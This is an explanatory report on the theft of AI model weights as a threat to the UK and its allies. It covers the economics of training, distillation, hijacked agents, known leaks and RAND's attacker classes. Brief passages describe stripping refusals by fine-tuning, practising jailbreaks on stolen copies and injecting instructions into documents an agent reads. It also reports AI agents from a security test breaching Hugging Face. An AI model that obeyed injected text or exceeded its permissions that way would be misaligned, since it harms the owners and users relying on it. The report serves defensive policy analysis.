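# Theft of AI model weights as a national security threat to the UK and its allies

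## Model weights and what a thief gains by copying them

A modern AI model is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. They hold what the model learned in training. A computer with the weights and a fairly short program for combining them can do whatever the model can do. The weights are stored in a file, which anyone with access can copy.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed, which means they hold the weights on their own servers and sell access to the models. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, which anyone may download. The UK government, in *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information from industry and academia, described model weights as "the trained parameters that encode a model's capabilities" and put their theft first in its list of what a successful attack on an AI system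 could involve. The concern is mainly with closed frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time. A criminal gang, terrorist group or hostile state with a copy of one might use it against the UK and its allies to write deceptive messages in bulk, break into computer systems, or steal money and computing power.

### How training makes weights, and why using them is cheap

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of small processing units that pass numbers to units in the next layer. A weight is the strength of one connection between two units. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the output is gibberish. During training, the developer's computers feed the network text, compare its prediction of the next token (a word or part of one, with about four tokens to every three English words) with the actual next token, and adjust each weight slightly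 to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of tokens, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic.

This first stage produces a "base model" with broad knowledge (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). A shorter second stage, which includes fine-tuning, continues the training on chosen examples and on human ratings of the model's answers. It produces a usable assistant and trains it to refuse certain requests. Anyone who has the weights and some computing power can fine-tune the model further, because fine-tuning changes the weights in the same way that the first stage did.

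Inference means running the finished model. The weights no longer change, and the computer works through the layers once for each token. The research group Epoch AI counts one multiplication and one addition per token for every weight in use. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* puts the computation per token at about three times as much in training, and takes 10 trillion tokens as a typical size for a training set. On those figures, a training run takes as much computation as 30 trillion tokens of inference. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes about one thirty-billionth of the computation used to train the model, and a smaller fraction if the training set is larger.

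The gap in cost between training a model and running it is just as wide. A study of protecting weights by the US research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent per thousand tokens for inference. Estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* show that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. Market prices give a guide to the current cost of inference. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Willison (2026) counted seven providers already offering it at the time, most at $15 per million tokens of output. At that rate, generating a thousand-word document costs about two cents.

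A thief who copies a model's weights avoids paying for more than the final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs for released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. The finished weights incorporate the results of all that work, including what it showed about which approaches to avoid.

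Inference takes little computation per answer, but a developer with a mass market gives a great many answers. OpenAI's reported output at one time was 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year, which by Epoch's arithmetic takes about as much computation as a training run. A thief who wants the model for a few operations of its own needs far less.

### The safeguards that travel with the file and those that stay behind

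Some of a closed model's safeguards are in its weights, and the rest are in the software and staff procedures around it. During fine-tuning, the developer rewards the model for refusing harmful requests, such as requests to write malware, and trains it to resist known tricks for getting round refusals ("jailbreaks"). Before that, the developer may remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The safeguards outside the weights are checks on who opens an account, filters that scan requests and answers, monitoring for misuse, and bans.

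These outer safeguards interrupt quite ordinary work, as a footnote to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card shows. Moonshot ran its rivals' closed models on 80 coding tasks, some of them related to cyber security. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task and hit a "fallback" on 13 more, which appears to mean that the service passed the work to a less capable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hit its "cyber guard" on 10. Only the service around a model can switch to another model, so a thief with a private copy of the weights would never encounter such a switch.

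The account checks, filters, monitoring and bans also remain on the developer's servers. Refusals trained into the model are copied with the weights, so a stolen model would at first refuse whatever the original refuses. But a thief can remove these refusals without much difficulty by fine-tuning the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Bengio and colleagues cite many experiments in which researchers undid safety training in this and similar ways. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND study, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that such guardrails "don't really matter" once an attacker has the weights.

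Bengio and colleagues report that filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data can be ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it risks weakening useful abilities. OpenAI used techniques of this sort in its gpt-oss open-weight models and reported that versions fine-tuned for harm stayed below its thresholds for high capability. Stolen closed models may not have this protection, because a developer that relies on filters and monitoring during use to prevent harm has less reason to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

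### What else the copy gives its holder

Besides avoiding monitoring and refusals, the thief can train the model further. A group could train it on exploit code, or on a target organisation's stolen correspondence, to give it skills or background that the developer never intended. The thief can also use the copy to test attacks on the service the developer still runs. Attackers can already use open-weight models to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to Bengio and colleagues, and a stolen copy would be a much closer match. They could attempt thousands of jailbreaks on a private copy without leaving any trace in the developer's logs.

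Some thefts would give access to a model that nobody outside the company has used. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that Banerjee says was written hastily, rates this among the better reasons to steal, because a state that was behind in AI could put the unreleased model to work on its own AI research.

The developer cannot recall a stolen copy. When someone finds a flaw in a closed model, the developer can fix it for every user at once, but the fix does not reach copies held by others. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The two models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. Hosting sites can take down public copies, which deters casual users but does not affect a thief who keeps the file private. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a secret passphrase into a model and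 use it to recognise a stolen copy. That would work only if the thief offered the model to the public, and it would not disable the copy.

### What the thief still has to find

The weights file needs serving software to load it onto accelerators and handle requests. Good serving software is free, and the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives a one-line command for starting the model with the serving program vLLM. This is easy partly because Moonshot wants people to run its models. It published a detailed technical report and three pieces of its infrastructure software with Kimi K3 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Someone who stole a closed model might have only the weights, and would have to work out how they fit together (the architecture) and write code to match. RAND did not regard this as much of an obstacle. The architecture is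 harder to keep secret than the weights because it is small and many employees need to know it, and an attacker may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

A thief who copies the weights also doesn't get the agent tools, which are the programs that let a model run commands, browse the web and work through a long task step by step, but can probably use public ones instead. On the software-engineering test DeepSWE, Kimi K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot AI's own agent framework and 67.3 with mini-SWE-agent, a small public one. On Moonshot's in-house coding test, it did slightly better with Anthropic's framework (73.7) than with Moonshot's (72.9). Two comparisons on one model are weak evidence about other models, but they give no sign that a capable model depends on its maker's tools.

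Missing staff knowledge is a more serious problem for the thief. According to a later RAND report, algorithmic insights, the methods a developer uses to make better models, exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A thief can learn few of them from the weights. Banerjee makes the same point, but adds that a thief might extract some of the contents of the developer's internal documents by prompting a model trained on them, and that an attacker skilled enough to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets too. A thief without those secrets has the stolen model but no special ability to build the next one.

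A stolen copy receives no updates, so it falls behind the frontier from the day of the theft. How much that matters depends on the thief's purpose. A state that wants to compete economically loses its advantage as newer models appear, although Nevo thought that a theft might still put it years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A thief who wants to do a particular kind of damage can keep using a model capable of it, whatever the developer releases afterwards.

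The last thing missing is hardware, and how much of it the thief needs follows from the size of the file.

### A model of one trillion parameters

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte (8 bits), would take up about 1 terabyte. To run at a useful speed, the model has to fit entirely in the accelerators' own memory. If each accelerator has 192 gigabytes, the model needs at least six of them (1,000 ÷ 192 = 5.2). Six hold 1,152 gigabytes, which leaves about 150 gigabytes for the working memory the model uses to handle requests.

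Developers can store each parameter in fewer bits by rounding it, a step that engineers call quantisation. Both figures shrink roughly in proportion:

| Bits per parameter | File size | Fewest 192 GB accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 11 |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 6 |
| 4 | 0.5 terabytes | 3 |

These are minimums for holding the model. Processing long documents or serving many users at once takes more memory. Someone renting equipment would probably rent a whole server, which commonly has eight accelerators.

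Real models are close to the sizes this arithmetic predicts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* has one trillion parameters, most of them stored at 4 bits. It uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, which saves much computation but little memory, because different ones may be used for the next token. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits, should take up 1.4 terabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. The excess presumably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot left at higher precision and from the scaling factors stored with the rounded numbers.

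Rounding often causes a substantial loss of performance in models that reason at length, according to Moonshot AI, which avoided the loss by training K2 Thinking with the rounding already in place. A thief who rounded a 16-bit model down to 4 bits might end up with a worse model than the one the developer sells, but the file would be a quarter of the size and quicker to smuggle out.

Running the one-terabyte model takes a lot of equipment for a household, and Martindale (2026), in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*, stressed that even a free model of that size needs serious hardware. But it takes a tiny fraction of the hardware used for training. Epoch AI estimated that one large OpenAI training run used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators for 90 to 165 days, at a rental cost of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the one-terabyte model would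 fit on 13 of them, which would cost roughly $20 to $39 an hour at the same rates.

### The threat claim in six premises

The claim that weight theft threatens the UK and its allies is really a chain of separate claims:

1. The weights of frontier models are valuable to people other than their developers.
2. Someone hostile to the UK or its allies can take them.
3. That party can run them.
4. The stolen weights add to what is already available to that party.
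5. The uses it makes of them harm the UK and its allies.
6. Present protections do not prevent the theft.

Copying a model's weights saves a thief at least hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs, which strongly supports the first premise. But the weights may be worth less to a thief than they cost the developer. Banerjee doubts that stolen weights would sell for much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Banerjee also doubts that a thief could make money by selling access to the model, because the original developer can run it more cheaply at scale. If these doubts are right, the first premise depends heavily on the fourth.

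Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. A careful thief would keep the theft secret, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

The premises must also all hold for the same attacker, which is easy to miss when each is established for a different one. The intelligence services of large states are best able to steal the weights, but they may have little interest in defrauding British pensioners. The gangs that do have that interest may be unable to get near a frontier developer's servers. They could still obtain the weights if a state sold or passed on what it stole, or if someone published the file. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish the weights because of the diplomatic consequences, but can imagine activists doing so on principle. After publication, the second premise would hold for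 every hostile group, and the hardware in the third would be the only remaining obstacle.

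## How weight theft differs from distillation, stolen access and hijacked systems

People use "model theft" loosely for at least five different acts, and the six premises concern only one of them, the copying of weights. A headline such as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) might suggest that somebody had broken into a developer's servers and taken a model. The accusation was actually that Chinese companies had put questions to American models in bulk and trained their own models on the answers. The five acts are:

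- Copying weights: taking the file itself.
- Distillation: training one model (the "student") on the answers of a stronger one (the "teacher"). The student has weights of its own, and the distiller never sees the teacher's.
- Theft of know-how: learning the methods by which a developer builds good models, from its code, its documents or its staff.
- Use of stolen or fake accounts: running a model through the developer's own service, on somebody else's account or on one opened under false details.
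- Hijacking a deployed system: turning an AI system that someone else runs against its owner or the public. An attacker might mislead an AI agent into misusing its access to email, defeat the safeguards on a public chatbot, or take over the server on which a model runs.

| Act | Does the attacker escape monitoring? | Can the developer cut them off? | What caps the scale? | How much of the ability do they get? |
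|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Yes | No | The thief's own hardware | All of it, as it stood on the day of the theft |
| Distillation | Not while collecting answers; yes once the student is trained | Only while they are collecting | The number of answers collected, and the hardware to train and run the student | Selected skills |
| Theft of know-how | Yes, after the theft | No | Computing power, data and skilled engineers | None at once, but help with building many later models |
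| Stolen or fake accounts | Partly: the developer sees the requests but not who sends them | Yes, one account at a time | Usage limits, bills and bans | Whatever the service allows |
| Hijacked system | Partly: the activity can look like the owner's | Often, though sometimes only the owner can | The system's permissions and budget | Whatever the system can do, plus its access to data and tools |

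Only weight theft gives an attacker all of a model's capabilities at once, in a form the developer can neither monitor nor withdraw. Distillation, stolen access and hijacked systems each lack at least one of these features, and a defence against one may do nothing against another. Banning suspicious accounts within minutes, for example, does not stop a dishonest employee from copying the weights.

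These categories can overlap. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists attacks that try to extract a model through its public service, for instance from the probabilities that some services return with each answer. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues used this approach to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. This was weight theft through queries, but one layer is no use without the others.

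### Distillation and the US advisory of September 2026

In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University carried out a small-scale distillation. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model to make 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to fine-tune an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). o1 has to answer each question only once, and the team can then use the answers to train as many models as it likes.

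Even a large distillation campaign collects little text compared with the amount used to train an AI model. Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Fox News. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, the total would be about 16 billion tokens, or roughly one six-hundredth of a 10-trillion-token training set. That much text can improve particular skills in a model that is already good, but it cannot replace the rest of the training. According to the Reuters article, distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

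On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. The details below about each company come from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

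| Company | American models it allegedly distilled | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, and Grok 4 | Training R1 and V3, including for legal work and agent tasks |
| Moonshot AI | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Training Kimi K2 and K3, including for coding and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service and agent tasks in its Qwen models |
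| MiniMax | Several Claude models, Claude Code and Gemini | Training its M2 model |
| StepFun | Several Claude and GPT-5 models | Coding and agent tasks in its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

Much of the evidence concerns patterns of use. The agencies describe groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. They also describe a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", who get round regional bans and make requests hard to trace. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that when a provider blocked one route, the traffic automatically moved to another. MiniMax allegedly redirected its queries to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A large business customer might show one or two of these signs, but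 would be unlikely to show them all.

The evidence for state involvement is weaker. The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld points out that they presented no direct evidence of state direction.

They also call the widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for training DeepSeek-V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But most of the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after the first releases of V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Answers from those models could have gone into later updates of V3 and R1, but they didn't affect the cost of the original V3. Only earlier models, such as some versions of GPT-4, could have added to that cost.

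Chinese officials have both denied the charge and defended the practice. On 27 July, six weeks before the advisory, when US officials were threatening sanctions, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce responded in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The spokesperson said that the accusations lacked any evidence, that Chinese models had followed American ones too closely for distillation to explain them, and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. At talks in Chengdu the same month, according to a US official quoted in the Reuters article, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. After the advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "self-reliance"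 and asked the US to stop making false accusations (Rozen and Vicens, 2026).

The regulators are right that distillation is a standard technique, and the US agencies accept this. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and distillation is not illegal in itself. The agencies object to distillation on a huge scale, through disguised accounts, in breach of the American companies' terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models.

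A developer can add distilled examples late in training, which weakens the ministry's point about timing, and MiniMax's alleged 24-hour switch suggests that some companies were ready to do so. Timing does count against the stronger claim that distillation explains all of the Chinese models' progress, because a company still has to spend months training the model that will learn from the examples. A US official told Reuters that Washington saw industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Counts of tokens and accounts cannot settle this disagreement, because they don't show how good the Chinese models would have been without the American answers.

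Distillation by a hostile state could threaten the UK and its allies even if nobody steals a weights file. The US agencies alleged that distillation improves China's military and cyber-attack capabilities. Reuters had earlier reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems meant to strengthen the country's defences, according to The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*. Such a system can run on local computers, where no American company can monitor it. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

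While a distiller is still collecting answers, the developer can close accounts, limit usage and share information with other providers. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a customer wrongly under suspicion would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. None of these measures work against someone who already has the weights.

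### Stolen accounts and hijacked systems

An attacker with a stolen or fake account has two advantages over one with a stolen copy: access to the developer's current model, and use of the developer's hardware without paying for accelerators. But the account is less useful for purposes the developer forbids, because the safeguards remain in place and every request passes through the developer's filters. The developer can also close the account, leaving the attacker with only the answers already received.

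Attackers weaken this control by giving false details and using large numbers of accounts. Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual for a keen user. Banning one account barely hinders an attacker who has thousands of others that still work. When attackers use stolen accounts, the victim pays the bill, and some criminals run businesses reselling the access.

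An attacker who hijacks a deployed system often wants the system's access and may not care how capable the model is. A company might let an AI agent read its email, open its files and make payments. An attacker who gets misleading instructions in front of the agent, perhaps inside a document it will read, may be able to make it use those permissions on the attacker's behalf. A mediocre model with access to a hospital's records could be worth more to a blackmailer than a brilliant one with no access. Stealing weights, by contrast, gives the thief a capable model but no access to any victim's systems.

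Attackers can also target systems that serve the public. If an attacker defeats the safeguards on a company's chatbot, the chatbot may give harmful help to people who ask for it, or false advice to people who trust it. In other cases, the attacker wants the computer running the model as much as the model itself. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, October 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent to take over AI models left exposed online, then used the models to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. If the victim is running an open-weight model on its own server, no developer is monitoring the model and only the victim can shut it down.

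British organisations' exposure to hijacking depends mainly on how they deploy AI. It grows as they give agents more permissions, however well American developers guard their weights. Organisations can reduce it themselves by narrowing those permissions, requiring human approval for payments, and blocking outsiders from their servers. Weight theft would increase the exposure somewhat, because an attacker could practise attacks on a private copy of the model behind the agent.

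### Why know-how is harder to guard than a file

A developer can keep its weights on a small number of servers and monitor what leaves them, but it can't do the same with what its researchers know. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report published in July, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied how to protect the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as new ways to structure a model, clean its training data, train it further after the first stage or run it efficiently. This knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, so an attacker has many places to look and needs to succeed in only one.

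The most valuable techniques can also be among the shortest to describe. Experts at RAND's workshop gave the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Someone could reveal the essentials of attention in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Smuggling out the one-terabyte model described earlier means moving far more data, which creates traffic that a developer can look for.

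Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an attacker might obtain such knowledge, in nine categories. Many have little to do with computers. The 20 experts they consulted judged that human intelligence work, and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, were highly feasible routes for all five of RAND's classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. The experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers combined into a five-point scale, so the results reflect how many experts thought a route feasible, not how often anyone has used it.

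The report defines five levels of protection for know-how, matching the five classes of attacker. The first two are mostly good ordinary security and sharing information only with those who need it. The third adds formal classification of secrets, programmes to detect disloyal staff, and separation between parts of the company's network. The fourth and fifth could require isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures may be impossible without a government's help.

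The main principle throughout is compartmentalisation, which means that few people know the whole of any secret. This seriously hinders a research company, where people make progress by talking to one another, so a developer might sensibly protect its weights to a higher level than its know-how. The paper gives the example of a company that aims for the fourth level for weights and only the second for techniques.

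Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years of progress cuts the requirement to one eighth. A state short of advanced chips would therefore find stolen methods very useful, and would benefit again with each new model it trained. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, similarly claims that stealing weights could erase years of technological advantage. But stolen weights supply a finished model that may soon be out of date, whereas stolen methods help the thief keep up as models improve.

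Without the computing power, data and engineers to train a large model, a criminal gang or terrorist group could do little with stolen training methods except sell them. Theft of methods therefore matters mostly to competition between states and companies, and only indirectly to fraud or terrorism in Britain. It is also easier to find in court records than weight theft. In 2024, for example, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets, a case Axios mentions.

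### Known thefts and leaks of weights

The finding by Bengio and colleagues that there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights by December 2025 needs qualifying. In October 2022 NovelAI, a small company that sells AI tools for writing stories and making pictures, announced that someone had broken into its code repositories and taken software and source code. Files from the breach soon spread through file-sharing sites. They included the weights of NovelAI's image generator, a version of the open-weight model Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on anime pictures, which hobbyists were soon running at home.

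That appears to be a public case of an outsider breaking in and taking weights, three years before the cut-off. The finding still holds if it covers only general-purpose models, which are the subject of Bengio and colleagues' report. An anime generator is a narrow tool, and most of the training behind it was already public. But the finding is too broad if it means nobody has ever stolen the weights of any commercial model.

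The leak of Meta's LLaMA is a different sort of exception. In February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. Any one of hundreds or thousands of people could have leaked them, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Nobody had to defeat Meta's security, so "leak" is a better word than "theft", but the result was the same as a theft for anyone who wanted the model. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but could not get the file back.

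A Mistral model leaked in a similar way. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a strong new language model online, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of the company's older models. These are the two cases RAND counted in its study of weight security. In both, the weights leaked after the developer had sent them to someone else. A closed developer avoids this risk by keeping its weights on its own servers, but takes it on if it sends copies to partners or customers.

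Two incidents in 2026 came closer to the kind of theft that worries governments. In July, intruders got into part of the systems of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, and no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models. It did not list weights among the losses, though the company was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data. The intruders were AI agents, which the evaluation group METR later traced to a cyber-security test at OpenAI. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how much thieves want weights, but it does show that a company that stores many models can suffer a serious breach.

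The other victim was Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. It discovered a breach on 6 October, and on 24 October attackers got in again through a cloud provider that hosted some of its development machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported that a well-known criminal group was behind the first attack, and that the losses included customers' secrets, datasets and "other AI-related data". *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, said Fireworks confirmed in November that the attackers had also accessed incomplete model weights belonging to some customers.

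If that account is right, Fireworks is a public case of criminals reaching model weights, less than a year after Bengio and colleagues' cut-off. It still falls short of the theft of a frontier model. Fireworks' customers use it to run open-weight models, among other things, so the files may have been fine-tuned versions of models that anyone can download. Incomplete weights are normally useless, because a model cannot work with layers missing. But if a customer had changed only a small part of a public model, the thief could download the rest. The attackers probably mainly wanted money. Fireworks linked the breaches to a wave of attacks in which criminals hijack companies' access to AI models.

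The public record contains a few losses of weights, but no confirmed theft of a leading closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Activists who wanted to free a model would publish it, and a gang might demand a ransom or offer the file for sale. Such thefts would probably come to light, so the lack of confirmed cases is good evidence that they have been rare or absent. It is weaker evidence against theft by a state, which would tell nobody if it wanted the model for its own use. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer might not notice the theft, and a developer that did notice might not disclose it.

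Suppose someone puts the chance that a thief has copied a leading closed model at 30%, before considering whether any such theft has become public. If nine in ten such thefts would have become public by now, the lack of any public case should lower the estimate to about 4%. If only one in ten would have, the estimate should fall only to about 28%. Nine in ten may be a reasonable assumption for activists and one in ten for an intelligence service, although nobody has good figures for either.

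The absence of recent disclosures is even weaker evidence, because even willing companies take time to disclose a breach. Notion, a software company that used Fireworks, heard of the breaches on 2 November but learned only on 6 November, 13 days after the second intrusion, that the attackers might have reached its customers' data. The breached company had already called in outside investigators by then.

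## Who could steal weights, and by what routes

The known losses of weights involved careless partners, or companies with far less to spend on security than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they are a poor guide to what a well-funded group could do against a leading developer. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, which counted the Meta and Mistral leaks, is a better guide. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including staff of frontier AI companies and government security specialists. It used their answers to grade attacks by the attackers' resources and to estimate which attackers could use each of 38 routes towards the weights.

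### Five operational capacities

RAND's scale of operational capacity runs from OC1 to OC5. Each step assumes more people, time and money, and a better starting position.

| Capacity | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing in place | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
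| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure or, for an insider, access to sensitive systems | Leading criminal gangs, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, including specialists in spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover and interception of communications | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored hacking groups |
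| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The scale grades operations, so the same organisation can appear at several levels. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they save OC5 operations for a handful of targets. A developer's risk of an OC5 attack therefore depends on how much one of those states wants its weights.

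RAND put dishonest employees in the same class as criminal gangs, OC3, because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the defences only partly overlap. An insider in this class may have no money and no hacking skills. But a senior researcher who already works with the weights can skip most of the steps a gang would have to complete.

### Criminals

Criminals appear to break into companies much more often than states do. In 2024 Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, dealt with almost four times as many intrusions by attackers seeking money as by state-backed attackers, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Cybercrime* (2025). The true ratio may be lower, because state spies try harder to stay hidden.

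The most capable gangs can do serious damage to technology companies. Lapsus$, a loose group that included British teenagers, obtained sensitive information from Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta and Samsung, partly by tricking staff and hijacking phone numbers. In 2022 it claimed to have copied about a terabyte of data from Nvidia, which designs most of the accelerators that AI developers use. A one-trillion-parameter model is about the same size. Gangs can also buy capabilities they lack. RAND reports that a "zero-day", a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. An OC3 budget would cover many of these, but an OC2 budget would cover only the cheapest.

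A gang's most likely motive for stealing weights is extortion. The gang could threaten to publish them unless the developer paid, and would not need to find a buyer or run the model. Selling the weights would be harder, for the reasons Banerjee gave. A gang that wants AI for fraud can already use hijacked accounts or open-weight models. If a gang with a million-dollar budget did want to run the stolen model, it could easily afford to rent a server.

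### Terrorists

RAND lists "well-resourced terrorist organizations" at OC3, alongside the leading gangs, but the public record suggests that few terrorist groups belong there. In 2015 Ardit Ferizi, a hacker from Kosovo, broke into an American company's server, picked out the details of about 1,300 US military and government staff, and passed them to Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who had joined Islamic State. The attack was at OC2 level because it involved one capable person and a weak target, and Islamic State got the data from a sympathiser rather than stealing it itself.

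Hezbollah, which the UK bans as a terrorist organisation, may be an exception. In 2021 the Israeli security company ClearSky linked it to break-ins on about 250 servers in several countries, including Britain. But the attackers mostly used flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. Unlike most terrorist groups, Hezbollah also has a state sponsor, Iran.

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said in October 2025 that terrorists had tried to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance of targets. Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined generative AI in an annual report published in July 2025, including the risk that chatbots could draw people into terrorism. The FBI found that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in May 2025 had asked an AI chat program about explosives. These uses of widely available AI show that some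 terrorists want its help, but not that any of them has tried to steal a model.

A terrorist group that wanted a frontier model's weights could most easily get them by waiting for a leak. After the LLaMA leak, anyone could get the model without money, skill or criminal contacts. A group could also buy the weights from a criminal gang that had them, but gangs have reason to avoid such a sale because it would bring counter-terrorism agencies after them. A group able to pay well could also get an open-weight model for free instead.

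A state might instead supply the model to its clients, as Iran has supplied weapons to Hezbollah and the Houthis for years. But a state that hands over the file loses control of it, and could face retaliation if investigators traced the model back to it. It could give its clients much of the benefit by running the model itself and passing on the results.

Theft by a terrorist group's own hackers looks least likely, because it demands skills that hardly any such group has shown. A sympathiser on a developer's staff is a more realistic danger. Rajib Karim, a British Airways computer specialist in Newcastle, secretly corresponded with the al-Qaeda preacher Anwar al-Awlaki about how to use his job to attack the airline. A court jailed him for 30 years in 2011. Someone in that position at an AI developer would count as OC3, whatever the group's own abilities.

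A terrorist group would find running a stolen model easier than stealing its weights. It would still need a server that the police did not know about and someone able to set up the software. These requirements would rule out many small cells and lone attackers, but probably not an organisation that controls territory or has a friendly government.

### Hostile states

"Rogue state" is a political label with no agreed legal definition. American officials used it in the 1990s for states such as Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. The State Department replaced it with "states of concern" in 2000, but it came back under the next president. What each government has done is a better guide to who might steal weights. The label is little help because it usually leaves out Russia and China, which have the strongest hacking services of any states hostile to the UK.

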